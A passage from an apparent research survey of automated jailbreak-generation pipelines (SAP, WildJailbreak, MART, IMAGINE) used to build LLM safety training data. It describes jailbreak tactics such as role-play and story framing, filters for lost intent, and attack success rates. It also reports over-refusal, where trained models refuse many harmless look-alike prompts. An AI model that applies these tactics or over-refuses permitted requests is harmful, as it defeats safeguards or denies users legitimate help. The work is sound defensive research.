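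Random errors by the judge would matter less than a consistent bias, because a biased judge's errors all push the examples the same way. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues at Amazon (2023) tested random errors in *FLIRT*, a similar feedback loop aimed mainly at image generators, by flipping some of the safety verdicts. In the version that kept the highest-scoring prompts as examples, 89% of prompts succeeded with 5% of verdicts flipped and 78% with 20% flipped.

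Later work found such biases in newer judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 models pairs of responses that were identical except that one began with an added apology. Most preferred the apologetic copy as safer, and one did so almost every time. The effect was much smaller when the two responses came from different models, with an apology shifting the overall result by at most 15 percentage points. These judges compared two responses, whereas SAP's judge scored one at a time, so the figures don't carry over directly. But SAP's own check tested its judge on harmful text and apologetic refusals, so a judge that only looked for an apology would have done very well on it.

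More recent judges also disagree about what counts as harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six models as judges and found them more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the regulated advice unsafe, unlike the other judges. Most of SAP's topics are overt harms, which probably helped its judge, but the judge is more likely to have made mistakes on fraud and politics.

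Using a different model as judge would be an improvement, and a panel of several would be better still. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels agreed more with people and were harder to mislead, although even the best panel reacted to irrelevant features such as apologies. A person could also read a sample of accepted prompts every few rounds to catch mistakes before they spread through the examples.

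### Whether the examples became too alike

A loop that reuses its successful prompts as examples can end up repeating a few phrasings. Mehrabi and colleagues saw this when they attacked one safety-hardened image generator. When they always kept the highest-scoring prompts as examples, the success rate was 90.8%, but only 30.8% of the prompts were unique. A more cautious version, which changed only one example at a time and kept the original seeds in place, had a success rate of 49.8%, with 96.8% of its prompts unique.

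The cautious version was probably better for training data than the high-scoring one. Each run generated 1,000 prompts. If "unique" means distinct, the high-scoring version produced at most 308 different prompts in all, while the cautious one produced at least 466 different prompts that worked. Adding a reward for variety to the high-scoring version produced more unique prompts but lowered its success rate somewhat.

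SAP should narrow more slowly than that because it draws three examples at random from a growing pool, so no single prompt can dominate every round. Li and colleagues' measurements support this. They scored overlap in wording, where a lower score means more variety. SAP scored 0.55, while four versions of the Amazon loop scored between 0.65 and 0.94. Their own method scored lowest, at 0.39.

Part of the improvement came from using rejected prompts. Li and colleagues gave their generator one example labelled as high-scoring and one labelled as low-scoring. When they replaced the low-scoring example with a second high-scoring one, the success rate fell from 80% to 68% and the prompts became slightly more alike. SAP discarded rejected prompts, so its examples lacked this contrast.

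These measurements cover a few hundred prompts, while SAP200 has 1,600. Deng and colleagues don't report any measure of variety, so we don't know how repetitive this largest set became. The risk remains with newer models. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes a progressive loss of variety when a model writes batch after batch without seeing its earlier output. Its experiments used GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on harmless subjects such as exam questions. The remedy combined three parts, none of which was enough alone: a memory that blocks near-duplicates, a filter for predictable ideas, and instructions that steer each batch towards something new.

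SAP did give its generator a little of its earlier output, but as examples to imitate. A similarity check before step 4 would have taken little compute and avoided testing near-copies.

Amazon later used its version of the loop on its own products. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), human evaluators write the seed prompts, a dedicated model expands them, and the prompts that draw a prohibited response go into the next round. The company runs the loop across several languages and kinds of input, and also uses it to look for false refusals.

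### Training on the prompts that still worked

Deng and colleagues built a second loop for defence. They tested one of the SAP sets on the model they wanted to protect and gave only the prompts that succeeded to the generator as examples. The generator wrote more prompts like them, and the team fine-tuned the model to refuse these new prompts. They then tested the original set again and expanded whichever prompts still worked.

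The choice of prompts to expand therefore depends on the model's current state, an idea that consistency training also uses. This focuses the effort where the model is still weak. The team also expected new prompts in each round to reduce overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely.

They tried the defence on both Alpaca-LoRA models, starting from SAP5, SAP10 or SAP30. The table gives average harm scores before and after.

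| Model | Starting set | SAP20 | Dual-Use | BAD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Before training | 8.49 | 6.63 | 4.12 |
| 7B | SAP5 | 0.01 | 2.14 | 1.69 |
| 7B | SAP10 | 0.06 | 2.08 | 0.96 |
| 7B | SAP30 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.93 |
| 13B | Before training | 8.30 | 6.33 | 3.44 |
| 13B | SAP5 | 1.07 | 3.39 | 1.83 |
| 13B | SAP10 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| 13B | SAP30 | 2.97 | 4.57 | 1.53 |

On the smaller model, 40 starting prompts did almost as well as 240. The near-zero scores on SAP20 are weak evidence of how the models would handle new attacks, because those prompts came from the same pipeline as the training data, and the paper doesn't state whether any appear in both. The Dual-Use scores are more useful because people wrote those prompts. On the 7B model, the Dual-Use score fell by about two-thirds, which is a real improvement but well short of the result on SAP20.

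Unexpectedly, SAP10 worked best for the 13B model, while SAP30, the largest starting set, left a Dual-Use score of 4.57. Overfitting may explain some of this. Deng and colleagues found that after several rounds the model would refuse correctly and then keep writing, adding stray fragments and sometimes what looked like a new attack prompt. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave these responses higher harm scores, but the team acknowledged that it couldn't score such outliers accurately. Some of the apparent harm was therefore probably a refusal followed by nonsense.

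To test whether fresh prompts helped, the researchers trained a second 13B model on the fixed SAP30 set in every round. Stray text was especially common with the fixed data. Writing new prompts each round lowered the harm scores somewhat on all three test sets and greatly reduced stray text on BAD+, but didn't eliminate it.

General ability changed little on five standard tests of reading and reasoning. The 13B model stayed within one percentage point of its original score on four of them and improved slightly on the fifth. The 7B model varied more, losing as much as five points on one small test. Its score on another test, COPA, appears to have dropped from 0.870 to 0.807 after training from SAP5, but 0.807 may be a misprint for 0.870, since every other COPA score in the paper has zero as its third decimal.

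These tests can't detect over-refusal. The software the team used scores each question by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so a model that refused everything in conversation could still do well. Over-refusal was a considerable risk because every fine-tuning example ended in a refusal and many of the prompts opened with role-play. Deng and colleagues included no harmless role-play prompts in training and didn't report testing any.

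## WildJailbreak and its filters for lost intent

Deng and colleagues gave their generator whole prompts to imitate. To make the WildJailbreak dataset, Jiang and colleagues gave theirs short descriptions of tactics, such as setting the request inside a story. A generator can apply several tactics at once to any request. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes no trial of the training prompts on a target model. The team relied instead on two filters to check whether rewriting had removed or weakened each prompt's harmful intent. Unlike SAP, WildJailbreak also includes many harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

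### Mining tactics from chat logs

The team started with conversations from WildChat and a similar public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. It selected single-exchange conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and sent each user's prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training. It kept the 16,854 prompts that drew a harmful response.

The researchers drew their 35 starting tactics from about 200 of these prompts, and GPT-4 then analyzed the full set. For each prompt, it extracted the plain request, identified which of the 35 tactics appeared, and defined any new ones, quoting the passage that showed each tactic. It recorded 105,438 instances of tactics, about six per prompt. Merging instances with similar definitions left 5,688 clusters.

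A few of the 35 original tactics, such as asking politely, hardly count as tricks. The Tulu2-7B step may explain this, because it also lets through plain requests that the model happens to answer. In the team's tests, a model trained on the same data as Tulu2-7B complied with 20.8% of plain harmful requests.

The count of 5,688 clusters depends on how similar two definitions must be before they merge, and the clusters printed in the appendix are fairly loose. One mixes ways of casting the model as a rule-breaking character with threats to shut the model down. Jailbreaks written by the automatic method PAIR yielded only 162 clusters, but the team analysed just 400 of those prompts, compared with nearly 17,000 from the chat logs. The average number of tactics per prompt is a fairer measure. It was 6.3 for the chat-log prompts, 4.6 for PAIR's and 6.6 for the hand-written DAN jailbreaks.

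For WildJailbreak's training data, the team directly used only the 500 most common clusters, less than a tenth of those it had found.

### Rewriting a plain request

The generator, either GPT-4 or Mixtral-8×7B, received a plain request and two to seven randomly chosen tactics with their definitions. It had to rewrite the request to ask for exactly the same thing in a way that was harder to detect. The team used two generators because they write differently even when given the same tactics.

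Combining tactics at random easily produces variety. A pool of 500 tactics contains about 2.6 billion combinations of four, and no prompt serves as the model for the next one, so the prompts can't become steadily more alike, as SAP's might. The wording varies less than the tactics do, though. The team removed many prompts with common openings such as "Imagine" and "You are a", yet the phrase "you are a" still occurs more than 15,000 times in the 82,728 finished jailbreaks. The generator also sometimes failed to apply a tactic that didn't suit the request.

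### The off-topic filter

A rewrite can stop asking for what the plain request asked. To catch this, the team used a language-inference model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They dropped any rewrite that the model gave more than a 10% probability of contradicting the original request.

This is a loose test for catching changes of subject, because texts on unrelated subjects rarely contradict each other. A language-inference model could easily assign the label "neither" to the rapid-response variant that was about suicide instead of identity theft, and the filter would then keep it. A check on harmfulness wouldn't remove the variant either, because it is also harmful.

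The appendix includes sample rewrites from the team's attack experiments, which used both filters. One plain request was for a social media thread claiming that vaccines cause autism. One rewrite of it is about vaccines and "gender transformation" instead, which is still misinformation but a different claim. It isn't clear from the appendix whether this prompt passed the filters.

Drift of this kind probably does limited damage in training. WildJailbreak reuses the plain requests' refusals, which warn about the specific request and suggest lawful alternatives. After a change of subject, the refusal no longer matches the harmful prompt, but the model still learns to refuse.

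### The low-risk filter

A rewrite can also keep the original subject but become too mild to matter. Another sample in the appendix started as a request for a script that corrupts a computer's hard drive, but the rewrite asks for one that disrupts the machine briefly and does no permanent damage.

To remove such prompts, the team trained its own classifier, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that labels a prompt harmful or harmless. Existing classifiers such as Llama Guard had made systematic errors on the team's data. Most of the training labels came from GPT-4, which labeled each prompt four times under different instructions. The team kept only the prompts that received the same label all four times. The final training set had about 16,000 prompts.

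Requiring agreement produces clean labels, but it also removes borderline prompts, including rewrites that have lost some of their harm. In a test on 3,091 prompts, the classifier matched human judgments on 90% of the plain prompts and 81% of the adversarial ones.

With a classifier that is 81% accurate, the share of passing prompts that are too mild depends on how often the generator loses the harmful intent. Suppose the classifier is equally accurate on harmful and harmless rewrites. If 80% of candidates kept their harmful intent, about 6% of the prompts that passed would be too mild. If only half kept it, 19% would be. In WildJailbreak, that would be about 4,600 to 15,700 mild jailbreaks, each paired with a refusal. The paper doesn't break the classifier's errors down by type, so the true number could be outside this range.

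### What the filters saved

The team measured the filters' effect by using rewrites of 41 plain requests to attack Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. The table gives the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack.

| Filters used | Attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|
| None | 3.64 |
| Off-topic only | 2.95 |
| Low-risk only | 2.62 |
| Both | 2.46 |

Together the filters cut the number of attempts by about a third. The low-risk filter alone achieved most of that, and adding the off-topic filter cut only another 0.16 attempts. With or without the filters, 95.1% of requests eventually succeeded.

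An "attempt" here is a prompt sent to the target. When a candidate failed a filter, the program picked new tactics and generated another, and those generations don't appear in the table. Filtering is therefore worthwhile if trying a prompt on the target and judging the response uses more resources than writing a replacement.

The paper doesn't report what share of candidates passed the filters, but the same figures give a rough upper limit. The filters raised the success rate from about 27% (one success in 3.64 attempts) to about 41% (one in 2.46). This means at most about 68% of candidates passed both filters, and fewer if some of the discarded ones would have worked. This estimate comes from 41 requests and one easy target, and the attack experiments always included one particular tactic that the training data did not, so the share for WildJailbreak itself could be quite different.

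### No count of discarded candidates

Appendix C of *WildTeaming at Scale* explains how the team built the dataset, but it doesn't give the number of training candidates generated or discarded. The 50,050 plain harmful requests led to 82,728 jailbreaks, an average of 1.65 per request, but we can't calculate a yield without knowing how many rewrites each request received. The appendix also omits how many prompts the team later removed because they had common openings.

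The appendix does give some numbers for the test set. The team rewrote harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and had about 12,000 jailbreaks left after both filters. It ran these on the weakest model from each of several families, kept prompts that broke at least one of them, and ended with 2,000. The true yield of the trial on target models was probably higher than the one in six these numbers imply, because about 41% of filtered prompts in the filter experiment worked on a single model, Vicuna-7B. The team most likely kept only a sample of the prompts that worked.

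*Reasoned Safety Alignment*, a later project, put WildJailbreak's prompts through a stricter check. It had a model without safety training answer each harmful prompt, and kept the prompt only if Llama Guard judged the answer unsafe. A prompt that had lost its intent should fail this test, since even a fully compliant answer would be harmless. Only 15,050 of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks, or 18%, reached the final dataset. However, only 25% of the harmless look-alikes reached it, even though they just needed a safe answer, which should have been easy. The project may therefore have left out much of WildJailbreak for some other reason, so 18% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how many jailbreaks kept their intent.

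### The four parts of the dataset

WildJailbreak contains about 262,000 prompts, each with a response for the model to imitate.

| Part | Prompts | Source of the prompts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 50,050 | GPT-4, across 13 categories of risk | Refusal by GPT-3.5 |
| Plain harmless requests | 50,050 | GPT-4, asked for questions that sound dangerous or touch sensitive subjects | Answer by GPT-3.5 |
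| Jailbreaks | 82,728 | Rewrites of the plain harmful requests | Refusal reused from the plain request |
| Harmless look-alikes | 78,706 | Rewrites of the plain harmless requests, using the same tactics | Answer by GPT-3.5 |

The plain harmless requests include questions about how to exterminate household pests and what "identity theft" means. The look-alikes wrap such questions in role-play, invented rules and the other tactics found in the chat logs.

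The team used the low-risk classifier in reverse on the look-alikes, keeping only those it rated harmless. An error here has the opposite effect from an error on the jailbreaks, because it can pair a harmful prompt with a helpful answer. (GPT-3.5 had its own safety training and presumably refused some of these.)

The two wrapped sets differ slightly in wording. The phrase "imagine you are" occurs 11,588 times in the look-alikes and 6,668 times in the jailbreaks, while "to create a" is more than twice as common in the jailbreaks. A model could learn to tell the sets apart by such phrases, and the problem might not show up on test prompts from the same pipeline. The team reduced this risk somewhat by replacing common openings in the test jailbreaks with synonyms.

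### Harmless look-alikes and over-refusal

The team's experiments with Llama 2 also show what each part contributed. They had removed every refusal they could find from the general instruction data, so the models learned to refuse almost entirely from WildJailbreak. The table shows how often the models refused harmless prompts and how often DAN jailbreaks succeeded.

| Safety data added | Harmless look-alikes refused | Harmless XSTest questions refused | ASR, DAN jailbreaks |
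|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 8.4% | 66.0% |
| Plain harmful requests | 2.0% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 54.8% | 7.2% | 44.3% |
| Both harmful parts | 54.4% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| Jailbreaks and look-alikes | 2.8% | 6.8% | 16.0% |
| All four parts | 1.6% | 8.8% | 14.0% |

The percentages fit a test of 250 look-alikes, though the released version has 210 prompts. With 250, the model would have wrongly refused 136 after training on harmful data alone, compared with 4 after training on all four parts. The jailbreaks caused the problem, since a model trained only on plain harmful requests refused just 2% of the look-alikes.

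Refusals on XSTest, whose questions don't imitate jailbreaks, rose only from 8.8% with the full dataset to 10.0% with harmful data alone. A developer who tested for over-refusal only with XSTest could have released a model without noticing that it refused more than half of harmless prompts with a jailbreak-like format.

The look-alikes also seem to have made the model safer. Adding them to the jailbreaks cut the success rate of DAN jailbreaks from 44.3% to 16.0%, even though the added examples contain no harmful requests. On jailbreaks from WildJailbreak's own pipeline, the success rate rose slightly, from 1.0% to 2.5%. A plausible explanation is that a model trained only on harmful examples learns to refuse anything in the pipeline's style, which works well on new prompts in that style but less well on jailbreaks that people wrote. Adding harmless prompts in the same style would make the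 model learn what a harmful request looks like, and that would carry over better to jailbreaks that people wrote. However, the models with look-alikes also trained on twice as much safety data, which could explain the improvement instead.

Gupta and colleagues reported a rise in attack success on WildJailbreak's own test jailbreaks after adding look-alikes. The 2024 results show a similar small rise on those prompts. Adding look-alikes might have helped against DAN jailbreaks in the later study too.

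The later study may have had less success against over-refusal partly because of how it chose its look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues used answers from the model they were training. They sampled four responses to each harmless prompt and kept the prompt if the model answered at least once, which retained 91% of the prompts on the larger model. That model refused 17.5% of the time on average. If the refusals had been spread evenly, fewer than one prompt in 1,000 would have been refused all four times. Since 9% were, the model must have been refusing certain prompts almost every time. The method discards these prompts, the clearest cases of over-refusal, because it has no answer to train on. WildJailbreak avoided this by taking its answers from GPT-3.5.

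Training on all four parts had little effect on general ability. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10.

### Attackers who keep rewriting

DAN jailbreaks are fixed texts, and WildJailbreak's seeds came from chat logs in which people were already using these jailbreaks. One of the 35 hand-written tactics has a DAN prompt as its example. The DAN results therefore show that the training carries over from synthetic prompts to human-written ones, but they don't show whether it carries over to unfamiliar tactics.

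*Reasoned Safety Alignment* ran a harder test. As a baseline for its own method, it trained two newer models on WildJailbreak and tested them against several published attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, training cut the success rate of GPTFuzzer, which relies on a set of jailbreak templates, from 86% to 6%, but PAIR's rate fell only from 74% to 67%. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's rate fell from 89% to 72%. Researchers promoting their own method have little reason to get the best out of a baseline, but that doesn't easily explain why the same trained Llama model resisted GPTFuzzer so much better than PAIR.

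The filters require each training prompt to keep its original intent and remain harmful, but nothing in the process adapts the prompts to the model that will train on them. PAIR, by contrast, changes its approach after each refusal, so it searches for attacks that the training missed.

Researchers still use WildJailbreak in 2026, both as training data and as a test. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested a defence on WildJailbreak's 2,000 test jailbreaks and 210 harmless look-alikes. *ReSI* (2026) takes its safety training data from WildJailbreak, but uses the 2,000 test jailbreaks only to check familiar attacks and has separate test sets for difficult and adaptive ones. This is sensible because WildJailbreak's tactics have been public for more than two years.

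### How much safety data the 2024 models needed

*WildTeaming at Scale* also varied the amount of safety data from 2,000 to 60,000 WildJailbreak items, drawn evenly from the four parts and mixed into 150,000 general examples.

| Safety items | ASR, jailbreaks from the same pipeline | ASR, DAN jailbreaks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 74.7% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 9.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
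| 10,000 | 6.0% | 24.7% | 3.6% |
| 20,000 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.6% |
| 40,000 | 4.5% | 12.3% | 2.4% |
| 60,000 | 2.3% | 14.3% | 3.2% |

The team concluded that robust safety takes far more than a few thousand items, and that its models needed up to 60,000 to score above 95% on an average of safe and helpful behaviour. The table supports this, but the first 2,000 items account for 90% of the improvement on jailbreaks from the same pipeline and about two-thirds of the improvement on DAN jailbreaks.

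Adding training items helped most where the test differed from the training data. Going from 2,000 items to 40,000 cut the DAN success rate by nearly two-thirds and reduced refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Beyond 40,000, neither improved. Each row comes from a single training run, and some larger training sets did worse than the next smaller one, so differences of a point or two mean little.

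### Choosing 700 examples out of 40,000

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, October 2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that training on 700 examples picked from a pool of 40,000 in WildJailbreak's training set gave safety comparable to training on the whole pool.

They worked with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. To track how likely a model was to refuse, they trained a probe, a very small classifier that estimates this probability from the model's internal activations. They trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, and its accuracy was above 95%.

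The probe can score the model's thinking at every word. In poorly aligned models, the score for a harmful prompt rose as the model thought and then stayed high, as if the model were going to refuse. The score then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, and the model complied. Yin and colleagues called this drop the refusal cliff. They traced it to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to later text. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%.

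For each training example, the team subtracted the final refusal score from the highest score reached during the thinking, then kept the 700 examples with the largest differences. These are prompts that the model had recognised as harmful and answered anyway.

The team compared this with two simpler methods. Keyword rules for spotting unsafe cases selected 21,566 examples, and Llama Guard, used as a judge, selected 5,616. The table shows attack success rates for two small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. JailbreakBench consists of plain harmful requests.

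| Training examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 21,566 chosen by rules | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 5,616 chosen by a judge | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 chosen by the probe | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

"Comparable" somewhat overstates the result, since attacks succeeded two to six times as often against the models trained on 700 examples as against those trained on the full pool. Still, training on less than 2% of the data produced most of the improvement, and it preserved slightly more of the models' general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 7B model scored 45.4% before training, 44.7% after training on 700 examples, and 42.9% after training on all 40,000.

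The figures don't show that rules or a judge need more examples than the probe. Those methods accept or reject each example, so the size of the set depends on how many pass, and Yin and colleagues didn't test a 700-example subset of the judge's 5,616. The results also don't include 700 randomly chosen examples, which would be a useful comparison because random subsets can do well too. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* trained a model on 500 random examples from its dataset of 80,426 and came close to the result from the full dataset, though it trained for 15 epochs on the small set and two on the full one.

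The method saves training time, but it needs a large pool of examples to choose from, access to the model's activations, and a passage of reasoning from the model for every example in the pool. If a developer still has to generate and filter the 40,000 prompts, the method does not reduce that work.

### Why both results may hold

The models had very different starting points. Jiang and colleagues trained a base model on data stripped of refusals, so it had to learn both which requests are harmful and how to respond to them. When trained without safety data, it complied with 72.5% of the pipeline's jailbreaks. The reasoning models complied with 19% and 38%, and according to the probe they already detected many harmful requests. A few hundred examples may be enough to make a model act on something it already detects, while teaching it to detect harm takes many more.

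The studies also use different standards for success. In one, an attack success rate of 6% counts as comparable, while the 2024 model reached 6.0% with 10,000 items, well before its makers were satisfied. Different judges scored the two sets of responses, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but much of the apparent conflict is about how low the attack success rate needs to be.

The two studies also used different tests. In the 2024 study, extra data helped most against DAN jailbreaks, but the later study tested only plain requests and jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. If 700 examples leave a model weak against jailbreaks from other sources, those later tests would probably not show it.

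They would miss over-refusal too. Yin and colleagues describe their pool as plain and adversarial attacks, mention no harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and measured general ability with multiple-choice questions. Their method favours prompts that the model came close to refusing, which probably leaves few harmless ones in the final 700. Even a small set can cause over-refusal, since Gupta and colleagues saw a severe case from only about 1,200 jailbreaks.

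That study also tested selection more fairly by comparing sets of equal size. It trained one model on the hardest half of the usable jailbreaks, meaning those that had succeeded most often, and another on a random half, with the same look-alikes added to both. For the 8B model, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time after training on the hardest half and 7.9% after training on the random half. But the model trained on the hardest half also refused 49% of WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes, compared with 30% for the other. The 3B model showed the same trade-off. Easier jailbreaks apparently help a model learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so a developer who keeps only the hardest examples will probably need more look-alikes.

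## Generators trained on their own accepted prompts

A developer who needs more accepted prompts can sample more candidates or raise the yield by retraining the generator on the prompts that passed. SAP feeds accepted prompts back to the generator as examples without changing its weights. MART (2023), IMAGINE (2025) and MultiBreak (2026) retrain the generator, each for a different purpose.

Like SAP's loop, retraining risks making the generator repeat what worked in the last round. To see whether a higher yield came with less variety, we need to measure both in every round, and none of the papers on the three systems reports both.

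### MART: a generator and a target that train in turn

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, started with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that could follow instructions but had little safety training. They used one copy as the generator and another as the target. The seeds were about 2,400 handwritten prompts, sorted by harmful subject and style of attack. The team used roughly 1,700 for training and kept the rest for testing.

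To prepare the generator, they paired seeds that shared a subject and a style, and trained it to write the second prompt when shown the first. They then ran four rounds of the same steps:

1. The generator received prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones.
2. The target answered them, and two reward models (judges that give a numerical score) rated each answer for safety and helpfulness.
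3. If the safety score was low enough, the prompt counted as a success. The team paired it with the older prompt that had inspired it and trained the generator on the pair.
4. If an answer scored above 0.8 for safety and above 0.4 for helpfulness, the team trained the target to give that answer.

The helpfulness threshold removes curt refusals. One answer shown in the paper scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so the target model did not train on it. Ge and colleagues tried a range of values for both thresholds, and the results changed little. They don't give the threshold for step 3, but in their tests they counted any answer scoring below 0.5 as unsafe.

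With one answer per prompt, these rules mean that the generator trains on the jailbreaks that work, and the target trains on prompts it already handles well. In the first round, however, the team also collected answers that the target wrote with a safety reminder in front of the prompt. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt, so they could still collect a safe answer to a jailbreak that worked only some of the time.

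The table shows how often the safety reward model rated the target's answers as unsafe. The Anthropic prompts come from a public collection that the team did not train on.

| Round | Hand-written test prompts | Anthropic prompts | Generator's own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4% | 26.7% | not reported |
| 1 | 15.4% | 15.1% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 31.9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 20.3% |
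| 4 | 4.8% | 6.9% | 10.2% |

On the hand-written prompts, the unsafe rate fell by 85% when scored by the reward model. Human raters found a smaller improvement, from 17.2% unsafe to 8.0%. Their ratings are more reliable, because the reward model had also selected the training data. Human raters judged ChatGPT's answers unsafe on 5.7% of the prompts and Llama 2-Chat's on 4.2%, so MART came fairly close to models that had needed far more human work. However, its helpfulness scores fell by 3–4% between the first round and the fourth.

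### Whether MART's generator improved

The last column of the table is the closest Ge and colleagues come to reporting a yield. It rose slightly in the second round and then fell by two-thirds, but it depends on the target as well as the generator, and the target was getting safer throughout.

Dividing the last column by the first removes some of that effect, because the hand-written prompts stayed the same. In the first round, the generator's prompts succeeded 1.9 times as often as the hand-written ones. The ratio rose to 3.2 and then 3.5, then fell to 2.1 in the fourth round. So the generator probably improved through the third round, even as its raw success rate began to fall.

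A comparison with an untrained generator supports the same conclusion. The team showed a fixed model several successful prompts and asked it for more, much as SAP did. Of the methods they compared, this one produced the least effective prompts and improved the target's safety very little.

In the fourth round, the success rate of the generator's own prompts halved, while the rate on Anthropic's prompts fell only from 7.3% to 6.9%. The target had apparently learned to handle this particular generator without becoming much safer against other attacks. The generator producing more repetitive prompts would explain this, but the target could also have learned to recognise the generator's style while the prompts stayed varied.

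Ge and colleagues don't measure variety by round, so their figures can't settle this. Their only comparison is between one and three examples in the generator's instructions. With three, the prompts were both less varied and less effective.

They also don't describe any check that a new prompt stayed on its subject. One printed example was supposed to be about illegal activities but asks a politician why certain tax cuts were so lucrative for the upper class.

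The team stopped after the fourth round because a success rate near 10% left too few working prompts to train the generator again. They thought further progress would need attacks written by people or generated by a different method.

### IMAGINE: training for variety instead of success

*Forewarned is Forearmed* proposes IMAGINE to fill the gap between safety datasets and real jailbreaks. The method trains a series of generators, each required to write prompts unlike those of earlier generators. The training does not depend on whether the prompts succeed.

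The seeds were 300 plain requests, each paired with a version that hides the request inside a harmless-looking scenario. The researchers had a model write 300 more pairs, which they checked by hand. They then trained a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, on all 600 pairs to produce a base generator, with a small penalty for staying too close to the scenario in the example.

They then trained six copies of the base generator, one after another. To compare texts, they used embeddings taken from inside another Qwen2.5 model, and they trained each copy to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

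- **Topic** (weight 0.6) keeps the new prompt related to the plain request, with a margin so that it doesn't simply copy it.
- **Contrast** (weight 0.2) is the average distance among the new prompts minus their average distance from the prompts of each earlier copy. Minimising it pulls a copy's prompts together and pushes them away from everything written before.
- **Distance** (weight 0.2) keeps the new prompt nearer to harmful requests than to harmless ones.

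The contrast term makes each copy's own output more uniform, so the variety has to come from differences between the copies. The first copy has no predecessors and trains without that term.

None of the three terms refers to an existing safety dataset or to real jailbreaks, so the training doesn't target the gap directly. The researchers examined the gap afterwards with t-SNE, which projects embeddings into two dimensions. In the resulting plots, the new prompts cover most of the area that the safety datasets occupy and lie closer to real jailbreaks than those datasets do. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because t-SNE can distort distances and areas. Measuring the distance from each real jailbreak to its nearest training example, with and without IMAGINE's prompts, would have been more convincing.

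### What IMAGINE's prompts achieved in training

The researchers fine-tuned three small models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. They took 3,000 examples from each of several sources. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for two of the models against two published attacks. PKU-SafeRLHF is a public safety dataset, and "reworded requests" are plain harmful requests that another model rephrased without disguising them.

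| Training data | Qwen2.5, GPTFuzzer | Qwen2.5, ReNeLLM | Llama 3.1, GPTFuzzer | Llama 3.1, ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| IMAGINE | 90% | 92% | 4% | 78% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 90% | 100% | 28% | 26% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF and reworded requests | 92% | 86% | 30% | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF and IMAGINE | 0% | 84% | 0% | 10% |

Against GPTFuzzer, adding IMAGINE's prompts to the public dataset stopped every attack, while reworded requests did nothing. Against ReNeLLM, reworded requests worked about as well as IMAGINE on both of these models, but on a third, Llama 3.2, the ASR was 34% with IMAGINE and 100% with reworded requests. Scenario prompts clearly help against some attacks, but against others a developer could get much of the benefit by rephrasing plain requests. Every rate in the full results is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 test requests per attack,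 so small differences mean little.

The contrast term seems to have helped. When Llama 3.1 was trained without it, ReNeLLM had an ASR of 96% and TAP, an attack that searches through many rewrites of a prompt, had an ASR of 24%. With all three terms, the rates were 78% and 0%. The improvement was similar on Llama 3.2 and smaller on Qwen2.5. More copies also helped, but the gains slowed after the sixth.

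Few of IMAGINE's prompts would have passed a trial on a target model. Their attack success rate was 20% on Qwen2.5, 10% on Llama 3.1 and 8% on Llama 3.2. The researchers present these low rates as reassurance that the prompts would make poor attack tools. At the same rates, a developer who accepted only working prompts would have discarded at least four-fifths of a set that improved these models' defences.

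Some prompts failed because they no longer asked for anything harmful. This happened to at least five of the 18 prompts printed in the paper. For example, a request for a book promoting illegal drugs turned into questions about whether such a book would be legal. The method uses the three terms of its training objective in place of an output filter, and the paper describes no check on the finished prompts. Training a model to refuse prompts like these could make it refuse other harmless requests, but the researchers did not measure this. Their only test for side effects on ordinary questions was MMLU, where the average score fell by up to five percentage points when they added IMAGINE's prompts to another dataset.

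IMAGINE can't show whether a higher yield reduces variety, because its generators were never trained on success and the paper doesn't report each copy's success rate. It does show that training for variety can produce useful data even when the success rate is low.

### MultiBreak: keeping what most targets fall for

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to build a large benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over two to six messages. They used the prompts to test models, not to train a defence. Their loop is a form of active learning, in which the system uses its latest results to choose its next training examples.

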